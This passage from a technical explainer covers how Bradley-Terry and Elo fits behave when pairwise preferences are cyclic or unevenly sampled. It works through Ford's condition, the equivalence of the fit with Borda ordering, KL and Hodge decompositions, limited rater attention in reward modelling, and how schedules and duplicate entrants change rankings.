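Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite and unique, apart from the choice of zero point, if and only if we can't split the items into two groups such that the first group won every comparison between the groups. A split with no comparisons between the groups also counts. Hunter restates the condition using a network with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. We must be able to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. A cycle through every item satisfies this condition.

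To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the first group won every comparison against the second. Raising all the scores in the first group by the same amount makes every result between the groups more probable and leaves the score differences within each group unchanged. Repeating this always improves the fit, so no finite scores maximize the likelihood.

The condition is also sufficient. If some margins grow without limit, the items separate into higher and lower groups with a widening gap between them. By the condition, at least one lower item has beaten a higher one. The probability of that result goes to zero as the gap widens, and so does the likelihood. The maximum must therefore be at finite scores.

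If the comparison graph is connected, the maximum is unique because the log-likelihood is strictly concave in the margin of every compared pair. Suppose two different sets of scores both reached the maximum. They would give different margins for at least one compared pair, so the scores halfway between them would have a higher likelihood than either, which is impossible.

If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the data are transitive and a ranking describes them completely, but they fail Ford's condition, so maximum likelihood has no finite estimates. If C always beats A instead, the estimates are finite even though no ranking describes the data. A convergent fit is therefore not evidence that the preferences are transitive.

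When the condition fails, Butler and Whelan recover the fitted probabilities from chains of wins, in which one item beat a second, the second beat a third, and so on. If there are chains from i to j and from j to i, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If there is a chain only from i to j, that probability is 1. If there is no chain in either direction, the data don't determine it. They add that when a fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is infinite estimates.

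This happens in real data. Hunter fitted the 2002 season of NASCAR car races with an extension of the model that handles whole rankings instead of pairs. He first had to remove four of the 87 drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered.

### A cycle with unequal links

Most cycles are not balanced, and then the fit no longer returns equal scores. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, again with 100 comparisons per pair. The win totals are:

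- A: 90 against B and 40 against C, making 130.
- B: 10 against A and 70 against C, making 80.
- C: 60 against A and 30 against B, making 90.

The fitted probabilities have to reproduce these totals. If the model predicts d fewer wins for A over B than A actually had, it must predict d more for A over C to keep A's total fixed. C then has d fewer wins over A, so it needs d more over B to keep its own total. The fit therefore lowers all three links of the cycle by the same amount, to 90 − d, 70 − d and 60 − d.

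The fitted probabilities must also satisfy the product rule from the previous section, which gives

(90 − d)(70 − d)(60 − d) = (10 + d)(30 + d)(40 + d).

The solution is d ≈ 23.4. Zermelo's procedure converges to the same solution. Starting from equal strengths, it gives A, C and B strengths in the ratio 1.63 : 1.13 : 1 after one round, 1.86 : 1.15 : 1 after two, and 1.99 : 1.15 : 1 at convergence. With the scores centred on zero, A has 0.41, C has −0.14 and B has −0.28.

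| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The fit ranks the items A, C, B, but the majority prefers B to C and C to A, so two of the three fitted probabilities are on the wrong side of 1/2. Any ranking of three items in a majority cycle has to reverse at least one majority. The ranking A, B, C would reverse only the majority for C over A, which is the narrowest of the three.

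The difference is large if we use the scores to predict individual choices. Picking the higher-scoring item would have been right in 160 of the 300 comparisons (53%). Picking the higher item in the ranking A, B, C would have been right in 200 (67%), and picking the majority winner of each pair in 220 (73%).

B ends up below C because of its results against A. B beat C by 40 wins in their direct comparisons, but C won 50 more comparisons against A than B did. The fitting equations add these results, so C finishes ten wins ahead. Xing describes the fit as a projection of the log odds onto those that scores can produce, and similarly finds that it can reverse the order of two responses.

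### The order follows total wins

B and C end up in the order of their win totals because the Bradley-Terry fit always ranks items by total wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this as a lemma, restating a 2024 theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

A short proof starts from the fitting equations. Let m be the number of comparisons per pair, and divide item i's equation by m. The left side becomes i's total wins divided by m, and the right side is the sum of σ(s_i − s_j) over all the other items j. Now add 1/2 to both sides. Since σ(0) = 1/2, we can treat the extra 1/2 as the missing term in which i faces itself. This gives

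(total wins of i)/m + 1/2 = g(s_i), where g(x) = Σ_j σ(x − s_j)

and the sum runs over all the items, including i. The function g is the same for every item, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So an item with more wins has a higher score, and two items with equal wins have equal scores.

This is the order given by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an item one point for every item ranked below it. An item's points are therefore its pairwise wins added up over all the ballots. The Borda order can disagree with Condorcet's pairwise majorities, so a Bradley-Terry fit with equal counts can disagree with them too.

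The fit sometimes reverses just one majority in a three-item cycle, rather than two. In the first section, a population split 45%, 30% and 25% among three rankings produced majorities of 70% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 55% for C over A. The win rates against the other two items sum to 1.15 for A, 1.05 for B and 0.80 for C. The fit therefore ranks them A, B, C and reverses only the narrowest majority, C over A.

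Reversals can also happen without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. A beats both rivals more often than not, but its win rates sum to 1.15 and B's sum to 1.35, so the fit ranks B first. These probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time.

With equal counts, a reversal is possible only if the strong condition fails. If the condition holds and A beats B more than half the time, then A does at least as well as B against every other opponent. A also wins more of their direct comparisons, so it has more total wins and a higher score. Data that satisfy the strong condition but not the Bradley-Terry model can give distorted probabilities, but the order will agree with every majority.

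The proof relies on two properties of the logistic curve. First, the curve makes the fitting equations depend on the results only through each item's number of wins. Thurstone's model weights each result by a factor that depends on the difference in scores, so the proof does not apply to it. Second, the curve is strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) studies a version that estimates the curve's shape from the data and allows flat stretches, where items with different scores can have a predicted probability of exactly 1/2. In that case, it recommends ranking items by the sum of their fitted win probabilities instead of by their scores.

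The equivalence also requires each pair to be compared equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* warns that the equivalence may fail when comparisons are spread unevenly over the pairs, as they are on most leaderboards.

### What the training loss minimises

The fitting equations describe the maximum, but not the sense in which the fitted probabilities are close to the true ones. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify that sense for any kind of data, cyclic or not.

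Take one pair with true probability p and predicted probability p̂. The expected loss per comparison is −p ln p̂ − (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂), which we can split into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p, p̂), where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and

D(p, p̂) = p ln(p/p̂) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p̂)].

H is the entropy of the choice, the loss that remains even if the prediction is perfect. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting p̂ when the true probability is p. It is zero if p̂ = p and positive otherwise.

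Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores affect only the divergence, so training minimizes the average divergence of the Bradley-Terry probabilities from the true ones. For the 90% cycle, the loss of 0.693 consists of 0.325 of entropy and 0.368 of divergence. For the cycle with unequal links, the average loss is 0.6615, of which 0.5363 is entropy and 0.1252 is divergence.

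If the true probabilities satisfy the Bradley-Terry model, the divergence can be zero for every pair at once, so the weights don't matter and the fit recovers the true probability of every pair that appears in the data. If the true probabilities are cyclic, some divergence always remains. The weights determine how it is spread across the pairs, so the scores can depend on which pairs the raters saw most often.

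The fit can reverse more majorities than necessary because the divergence does not count reversals. In the example with unequal links, the best scores that don't put C above B tie the two, with A ahead of both. Their average loss is 0.6627, compared with 0.6615 for the actual fit. So a reduction of about 0.001 per comparison was enough to place C above B, although raters preferred B to C 70% of the time.

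The divergence also grows without limit as p̂ approaches 0 for a result that does happen, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. On a cycle, any large margin is a confident mistake about some pair, which helps explain why a balanced cycle produces ties. Entropy provides a related explanation. Fang and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model has the largest total entropy of any table of comparison probabilities with the same average result for each item. With equal counts, the fit therefore makes individual results as unpredictable as the win totals allow. If all the totals are equal, every probability can be 1/2, the least predictable value.

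More data does not remove the remaining divergence. Pukdee and colleagues illustrated this with synthetic comparisons among 16 items. They started from probabilities that satisfy the Bradley-Terry model, then altered them so that no scores fit exactly but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. They trained a small neural network on 128 to 131,072 comparisons from each version.

| | Error in the scores, fewest → most comparisons | Error in the probabilities, fewest → most comparisons |
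|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry holds | 0.24 → 0.10 | 0.069 → 0.028 |
| Bradley-Terry fails | 0.25 → 0.07 | 0.102 → 0.066 |

The first column measures the distance from the best-fitting scores, and it shrinks in both versions. The second measures the distance from the true comparison probabilities, and with the most data it is more than twice as large when the model fails. The altered probabilities were built to have known best-fitting scores, so the experiment checks the theorem but doesn't estimate how large the error is for real human preferences.

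## How cycles distort margins

A cycle can change the size of the fitted margins as well as their order. In the cycle with unequal links, A beats B 90% of the time, but the fitted probability is 67%. We can explain the gap by splitting the log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that they can't.

### Splitting the log odds

In that example, the win rates of 90%, 70% and 60% correspond to log odds of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so the cycle sum is 3.45. Scores can only produce log odds with a cycle sum of zero. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of squares, takes an equal share of 3.45/3 = 1.15 from each link:

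| Pair | Log odds | Score-like part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |

The score-like part matches scores of 0.60 for A, −0.15 for C and −0.45 for B, allowing for rounding. The cyclic part favours each item over the next in the cycle by the same amount, so it gives no item an overall advantage.

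Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed how to make this split for any set of items. They treat the log odds as a flow along the edges of the comparison graph and choose the scores that minimise

Σ w_ij [ℓ_ij − (s_i − s_j)]²,

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and w_ij is the weight of each pair, usually its number of comparisons. The differences between these scores are the score-like part, and whatever remains is the cyclic component. At every item, the weighted flow of the cyclic component in equals the flow out. The split is unique, and mathematicians call it the combinatorial Hodge decomposition. If raters compare every pair equally often, the scores have a simple formula. Each item's score is the sum of its log odds against all the others, divided by the number of items. For A, this gives (2.20 − 0.41)/3 = 0.60.

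The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the total. In the example, the squared log odds total 5.71, with 1.74 from the score-like part and 3.97 from the cyclic component, so scores miss about 69%. Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the cyclic component as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They stress that a large cyclic component need not come from noise or error, since real preferences can be cyclic.

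The cyclic component has one part that comes from triangles of compared items and another, called the harmonic part, that comes from longer loops. Suppose raters compare six items only around a ring, and each item beats the next 60% of the time. The ring contains no triangles, but the log-odds around it sum to 6 × 0.405 ≈ 2.43. No scores can reproduce this sum, because score differences around a loop always add up to zero. When raters compare every pair, the harmonic part is always zero.

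### The fit as a projection

The Hodge decomposition uses least squares, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses maximum likelihood. The two nearly coincide when every comparison is close to even. Writing each observed win rate as σ(ℓ_ij), we can restate the fitting equations from the previous section as

Σ_j n_ij [σ(ℓ_ij) − σ(s_i − s_j)] = 0.

Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, with σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Substituting this and multiplying by 4 gives

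Σ_j n_ij [ℓ_ij − (s_i − s_j)] = 0.

These are the equations for the least-squares scores, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. So when the log odds are small, the fit keeps the score-like part and discards the cyclic component.

Xing proves that the error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the log odds, because the logistic curve has no quadratic term at zero. When the log odds are small, halving them all should therefore cut the error by a factor of about eight. In the running example, the projection gives A a margin of 1.05 over B and the likelihood gives 0.69, a gap of 0.36. Halving the log odds reduces the gap to 0.06.

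### The one-eighth rule

The same straight-line approximation tells us how much predictive information the scores lose. Near even odds, the KL divergence between a true probability p and a prediction p̂ is about 2(p − p̂)². The difference p − p̂ is about a quarter of the difference in log odds, so the divergence is about one eighth of the squared difference in log odds. The best scores leave only the cyclic component unexplained, which gives Xing's rule:

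average loss from using scores ≈ (1/8) × average squared cyclic component.

The average weights each pair by its share of the comparisons. For a balanced cycle, the cyclic component is simply the log odds of each link, and we can compare the rule with the exact loss:

| Each item beats the next with probability | Log odds | One-eighth rule | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
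| 2/3 | 0.69 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.603 | 0.368 |

The rule works well for mild cycles but overstates the loss from strong ones. The log odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1, while the loss from using scores can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because equal scores give a loss of ln 2 on any data. For the cycle with unequal links, the rule gives 1.15²/8 ≈ 0.165, while the exact figure is 0.125. On the Chatbot Arena votes to which Xing applied it, the rule was only about a tenth too high, even though some of those log odds were not small.

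A fit can get the margins wrong with little effect on the loss. In the 60% cycle, it predicts an even split for every pair, although raters favour one side by 3 to 2. Correcting all three predictions would lower the loss per comparison by only 0.020, from 0.693 to 0.673, because choices this close have a high loss even when the predicted probabilities are accurate.

### Equal steps in probability

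When the log odds are large, the likelihood and the projection divide the correction differently:

| Pair | Observed | Least-squares projection | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The projection subtracts 1.15 from each link's log odds, whereas maximum likelihood, as shown in the previous section, subtracts 0.234 from each link's probability. Equal drops in probability produce unequal drops in log odds. Going from 0.90 to 0.67 lowers the log odds by 1.51, while going from 0.60 to 0.37 lowers them by only 0.96. The strongest preference in the cycle, A over B, therefore loses the most margin, falling from 2.20 to 0.69.

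The two methods can even produce different rankings. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 90% and B beats C 99%. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, maximum likelihood ranks A first, in line with the majority preference for A over B, because A's win rates add up to 1.50 and B's to 1.39. The projection ranks B first because B's log odds against C are 4.60, more than twice A's 2.20.

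According to Okahara and colleagues, if raters report how much better one item is and compare every pair equally often, a least-squares fit of scores recovers the score-like part of their average reports. If the raters only pick winners, comparing every pair equally often does not guarantee this. So we can't interpret a Bradley-Terry score as the score-like part of the log odds unless the choices are fairly close.

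### When the flattening stays local

A cycle among some items need not affect the margins of others. Take the balanced cycle of A, B and C, and add an item D that beats each of them 80% of the time. The fit gives A, B and C equal scores, so it misses the cycle and predicts 50% for each pair among them. It puts D ahead by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which predicts D's 80% exactly. We can check this fit with win totals, since D's predicted wins are correct against each opponent and equal scores match the win totals within a balanced cycle.

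This is a special case of a more general rule that holds when every pair is compared equally often. Suppose the probabilities satisfy the Bradley-Terry model, and the same amount is then added to the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each of the three items gains as many expected wins against one of the others as it loses against the other. The win totals therefore stay the same, so the fitted scores do too, and the model misfits only those three pairs.

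Most cycles have unequal links. If we add the same D to the earlier example of such a cycle, the fitted probabilities that D wins are 74% against A, 84% against B and 82% against C, although the true figure is 80% for all three. The cycle gives A a higher score than B and C, and the model uses that same score when it compares A with D. D still ranks clearly first, but its fitted margins depend on the comparisons among A, B and C.

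Jiang and colleagues use food to explain when we can trust the coarse order. Suppose gourmets have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large triangular part and a small harmonic part roughly indicate this situation. This reading needs some care when raters compare every pair, because the harmonic part is then zero whatever the preferences are. A strong cycle between the top, middle and bottom items would also count as triangular, and it could make the coarse order unreliable.

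### Wrong margins without a majority cycle

Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, distinguish cyclic components from cyclic majorities. In their example, three items, A, B and C, have equally spaced scores with a margin of α between neighbours, and a cyclic component adds β to each link of the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Their data are measured preferences, but the algebra is the same for log odds. A leads B and B leads C by α + β, while A leads C by 2α − β. Strong stochastic transitivity holds as long as β is at most α/2, and a majority cycle appears only when β exceeds 2α. Between these limits, the majorities still rank the items A, B, C, even if β exceeds α.

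For example, let α = 0.2 and β = 0.3. A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62%, and A beats C 52%. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks the items correctly, but it gives these probabilities as 55%, 55% and 60%. Raters barely distinguish A from C, but the fit makes this the largest margin of the three.

Xing gives an example in which the order is wrong too. Three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small and positive. Every majority favours the better response, so there is no majority cycle. The cycle sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, and the projection subtracts 5ε/3 from each link of the loop A→B→C→A. A's lead of ε over B becomes a deficit of 2ε/3. With C's score fixed at zero, A gets 8ε/3 and B gets 10ε/3.

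Setting ε = 0.4 gives the limited-attention example from the section on strong stochastic transitivity, which we can now fit:

| Pair | Difference in true reward | Choice probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

B overtakes A because it beats C more often than A does. More data would not help, since these values are fitted to the exact choice probabilities. The reversal occurs for every positive ε below about 0.63. Above that, A beats each of the others more than about 65% of the time, which is enough to keep it ahead.

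Three years earlier, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) had found the same problem in games. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, they studied three players. The first beats each of the others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. Both probabilities are above 1/2, so the players have an obvious order. But the ratings that minimise the Elo model's loss, with all pairs weighted equally, rank the second player above the first for a substantial range of values, where γ is close to 1/2 and δ is close to 1.

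Since the fit ranks players by total wins, we can work out this range exactly. The first player's win rates add up to 2γ and the second's to 1 − γ + δ, so the ratings wrongly put the second player above the first whenever δ > 3γ − 1. If the first player wins 55% of the time, this happens when the second beats the third more than 65% of the time. If the first player wins at least two thirds of the time, it cannot happen for any δ. Xing's example has the same form, with γ = σ(ε) and δ = σ(5ε).

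Bertrand and colleagues use "transitive" to mean that there are no majority cycles, which is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity when no pair is tied. Their title contrasts this with "additive", which means that log odds add up along a chain of players. Elo assumes additivity, so the absence of majority cycles is not enough to justify its margins or even its order. Strong stochastic transitivity would ensure that the order is correct, as the previous section showed, but their example violates that condition whenever δ is larger than γ.

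### Limited attention

Xing's explanation for such patterns is that some differences are harder to notice than others. The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of examining the options against the effort it takes. If that effort has a cost of κ per unit of information, the person's log odds of choosing one option equal the difference in value divided by κ, plus a term for whatever they tend to choose by default. Xing simplifies this to

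log odds = η + β × (difference in true reward),

where β is an attention multiplier and η is the default. Both can vary from pair to pair. The default may reflect the order of presentation or a familiar format, as well as prior expectations. Xing treats the formula as a working model that the theory motivates but does not strictly imply.

Unequal attention can cause the reversal even without defaults. The multipliers are ε for A against B, ε/2 for A against C and 5ε for B against C, so a given difference in reward affects the choice between B and C ten times as strongly as the choice between A and C. This could happen if B and C are almost the same answer except for an obvious mistake in C, while A is a different answer whose advantages take effort to check. Raters would choose B over C almost without thinking, but A over C only slightly more often than not, even though A's advantage over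 C is twice as large as B's.

A more flexible reward model cannot undo this, because the choices don't determine the true rewards. Xing proves that any rewards can produce the observed probabilities if defaults are unrestricted. Even without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majorities can produce them if each pair can have its own multiplier. In the example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and rewards of 10, 9 and 0 both fit the choices perfectly. More votes of the same kind would measure the choice probabilities more precisely but would not distinguish between these possibilities.

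A nonzero cycle sum can come from limited attention, from pooling raters with different rankings, or from a logistic curve of the wrong shape. The reversal depends only on the log odds, so the fit makes the same error whatever the cause. The cause does matter for deciding whether the error is worth worrying about, because A is the better response in Xing's example only under the true rewards we assumed.

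### Three explanations for a small margin

A fit can give two responses nearly equal scores, and so the same small margin, for different reasons. The simplest is indifference, where people think the responses are about equally good. Another is cyclic conflict, where people strongly prefer one of the two but other comparisons cancel out that preference. A third is that one response is much better but raters don't notice.

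In the second case, the observed win rate is far from 1/2, as in the balanced 90% cycle, so we can identify it from the votes on the pair itself. The first and third cases are harder to separate because the observed win rate is close to 1/2 in both. If the reward difference is 1 and the attention multiplier is 0.05, raters choose the better response 51% of the time, just as they would if the difference were 0.05 and they gave it full attention.

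In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, evenly split pairs are the most informative ones to label, because a small change in the margin has its largest effect on the probability there. Xing shows that with limited attention, the information a vote carries about the reward difference also scales with the square of the multiplier, so an evenly split pair may be uninformative. By Xing's lower bound, telling a true difference of +1 from one of −1 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 votes if the multiplier is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1, and no number of votes is enough if it is 0.

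Xing argues that this ambiguity is most dangerous for safety-relevant comparisons. Raters may split evenly between an honest answer and one that is fluent but subtly misleading, and the Bradley-Terry loss then pushes the two rewards together. Better evaluation, such as giving raters more time or help with checking claims, could reveal the difference by raising the multiplier, but collecting more votes under the same conditions would only confirm the even split.

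Measurements other than the choice might also help. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The slope of the log odds against the true difference varied sixfold between participants, which supports the idea that the same difference affects some people's choices much more strongly than others'.

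The experiment is weaker evidence about hidden flaws in written answers, because all the relevant information was visible on the screen and response times were longest when the options really were close. A rater who overlooks a false claim in a fluent answer might take just as long as one who finds the two answers equally good.

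## How ratings depend on which pairs are compared

The fits so far mostly assumed that raters compare every pair equally often, which is rarely true of real data. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, examined 11.6 million online chess games between about 185,000 players. The average player played 125 games, so they met fewer than one in a thousand of the others, but the ratings predict a result for every pair. In the long run, the ratings don't depend on which pairs are compared if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparison graph is connected, but they do if the preferences have a cyclic component.

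### Fits without a loop

In the running example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. Suppose raters never compare A with C. The model can then match both observed win rates exactly. It predicts the third pair by multiplying the odds of 9 to 1 and 7 to 3, which gives 21 to 1. It therefore predicts that A beats C about 95% of the time, although C actually wins 60%.

Leaving out a different pair gives a different ranking:

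| Pairs compared | Ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C 95% | 40% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B beats A 78% | 10% |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C beats B 93% | 30% |

All three fits are perfect on the pairs used to fit them, and each item comes first in one of the fits. On the Elo scale, A is 529 points above C in the first row and 70 points below C in the second. The difference of 599 points is the cycle sum of 3.45 converted to Elo points.

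In the earlier examples, the cycle made the fitted margins smaller. This happens only when the compared pairs form a closed loop, because otherwise the win rates cannot contradict each other. Without a loop, the model predicts the result for an uncompared pair by adding the log odds along the chain of comparisons that connects them. When the true preferences are cyclic, the model can assign a high probability to the wrong winner, and the error cannot be detected from the data.

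A few comparisons between A and C close the loop but barely change the fit. The fit still takes the same number of wins off each link, and that number is a much larger share of a pair that raters seldom compare. The next table varies how often they compare C with A for every 100 comparisons of each other pair:

| C–A comparisons | A over B (true 0.90) | B over C (true 0.70) | A over C (true 0.40) | Ranking |
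|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.95 | A, B, C |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.91 | A, B, C |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.63 | A, C, B |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.43 | C, A, B |

With 10 comparisons, the fit is wrong by about 5 percentage points on the two common pairs and by 51 on the rare one. The training loss weights each pair by its frequency, so errors on rare pairs add little to it.

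### The selection theorem

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable whenever scores cannot reproduce the log odds. Let q_ij be the probability that the next game is between i and j, and call the whole set of these probabilities the schedule. With ratings in log-odds units, the expected change in player i's rating after one game is

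K Σ_j q_ij [p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)].

They call a set of ratings final if this expected change is zero for every player, which means

Σ_j q_ij p_ij = Σ_j q_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

The step size K no longer appears in the equations. They are now the maximum-likelihood fitting equations with long-run frequencies in place of counts, so the final ratings are the ones we would get by fitting the model to unlimited data from that schedule.

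Provided no probability is 0 or 1, a schedule has exactly one set of final ratings, apart from the choice of zero point, if and only if its comparison graph is connected. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove that final ratings exist by showing that ratings very far apart overstate the favourites' chances, so the expected update pulls them back together. The update therefore maps a large enough ball of ratings into itself, and because it is continuous, it has at least one fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Uniqueness follows from the same concavity argument as for finite data. If the graph is disconnected, we can raise all the ratings in one group by the same amount without changing the prediction for any game that takes place, so the final ratings are not unique.

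The selection theorem states that if the log odds are not differences of scores, at least two schedules give different final ratings. The proof uses schedules whose graphs are trees, which are connected graphs with no loops.

1. If no scores reproduce the log odds, some loop has a nonzero cycle sum. Two items i and j on that loop are then joined by two routes along which the log odds add up to different totals.
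2. We choose one tree that contains the first route and another that contains the second. This is always possible, because we can extend any route without loops to a tree by adding the remaining items one at a time.
3. On a tree, the final ratings match every compared pair exactly, so r_i − r_j equals the total along the route from i to j. The two totals differ, and so do the final ratings.

Conversely, if the log odds are differences of scores, those scores satisfy the final-rating condition under every schedule, because each term in the sum is zero. So the final ratings are independent of the schedule exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The absence of a majority cycle does not guarantee this independence.

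Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan call the set of all possible final ratings the "Elotope" of a game. It is a single point if the model holds and contains infinitely many points otherwise. In the running example, it includes any ratings that predict a probability below 0.90 for A over B, below 0.70 for B over C and below 0.60 for C over A. Those ratings are final if we compare each pair with a frequency inversely proportional to the gap between its true and predicted probability.

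With gaps of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, equal ratings meet these conditions if A–B, B–C and C–A games occur in the proportions 1 : 2 : 4, because each player then wins exactly half of its games. Small adjustments to this schedule can produce any of the six possible rankings, so an organiser who knew the probabilities could decide who comes first without influencing any result.

### Ratings that never stop moving

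Final ratings are those at which no player's rating is expected to change, though actual ratings still change after every game. Suppose only A and B play, with K at 32, and A wins 90% of the games. The final gap is 382 points, at which A gains 3.2 points for a win and loses 28.8 for a defeat, so nine wins balance one defeat. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan point out that the ratings may never exactly equal their final values.

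They settled for this definition because they could not show that Elo ratings have a stationary distribution, a long-run pattern of fluctuation that further games leave unchanged. But according to Tang and colleagues, David Aldous proved in 2017 that such a distribution exists and is unique, without assuming that players have true scores.

Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, assume that true scores exist and that opponents are drawn uniformly at random. They prove that the distribution of the ratings approaches its stationary distribution exponentially fast, and that the ratings' average distance from the true scores is at most of order √K when K is small. Their simulations suggest that this distance does scale as √K, so cutting a small K to a quarter should roughly halve it. Even averaged over time, a player's rating usually differs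 slightly from the true score because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

Ratings can also need more matches to converge than the data contain. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, analysed six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams and found that the vast majority of teams' ratings had not converged. Ratings that have not converged also depend on the teams' initial ratings and the order of their matches.

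*The self-justifying Elo rating system* (Langholf, 2018) proposes a way to make ratings independent of the order of games. It sets each player's rating to a constant times the difference between the player's actual wins and the wins expected under the new ratings. Exactly one set of ratings satisfies this condition, whatever the order of the games. If the same results repeat many times, the difference per game shrinks towards zero, so the ratings approach the maximum-likelihood fit whenever that fit is finite. The ratings therefore still depend on who played whom.

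### When strong transitivity is not enough

With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that the fitted order agrees with every majority. Tang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails for other schedules. In their example, five players satisfy the strong condition in the order 1 to 5, and player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time. The schedule has only four pairings, all equally frequent:

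| Pairing | First player wins |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |

Player 3 meets only the weakest player and nearly always wins. Player 2's rating depends on player 4, who barely beats player 5. The ratings therefore place player 3 above player 2 and predict that player 3 has a 98% chance of beating player 2, when the true chance is 40%.

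Confidence intervals do not account for this, because they describe how much the ratings would vary if we collected new data with the same schedule. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games from the example and resampled them to measure the uncertainty of each rating. They report that the order can be wrong even among players whose ratings are confidently separated.

The guarantee also holds for some unequal schedules, such as those where each player has its own activity level and q_ij is proportional to the product of the two players' levels. Active players then meet more often, but nobody seeks out or avoids particular opponents. Tang and colleagues prove that the final ratings under such a schedule rank players by their average win rate against the pool, counting a player's game against itself as an even match. Under the strong condition, this order agrees with the true one.

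### Adding copies of an item

Adding near-copies of an item changes the mix of matchups, even if every pair plays equally often. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three AI agents. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, the Elo model gives A only about a 63% chance of beating C.

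Exact copies split their games with each other evenly and get equal ratings. Ten copies of B therefore have the same effect as playing A–B and B–C ten times as often as A–C. With one B, the maximum-likelihood fit gives A a 78% chance of beating C. As the number of copies grows, this falls towards 57%, the probability we get by multiplying the odds of the two close matches, A–B and B–C. The ranking stays A, B, C because these probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

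If there is a majority cycle, copies can change the ranking too. In the running example, a round-robin tournament, in which every pair plays equally often, ranks the items A, C, B. The number of copies changes this as follows:

| Entrants | Ranking |
|---|---|
| one of each | A, C, B |
| ten copies of A | C, A, B |
| ten copies of B | A, B, C |
| ten copies of C | B, C, A |

Copying an item helps whichever rival beats it. We can check the last row by counting expected wins when each pair meets once. B is expected to win 7.1 of its 11 games, each copy of C 5.4 and A 4.9. A goes from first to last although none of its win probabilities has changed. Three copies of C are enough to put B ahead of A.

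Lanctot and colleagues note that near-copies can enter an evaluation accidentally, when developers test variants of the same system, or deliberately. They argue that adding near-copies should not change a ranking, and they list some voting rules that meet this requirement, including ranked pairs and the Schulze method.

### Choosing opponents by current rating

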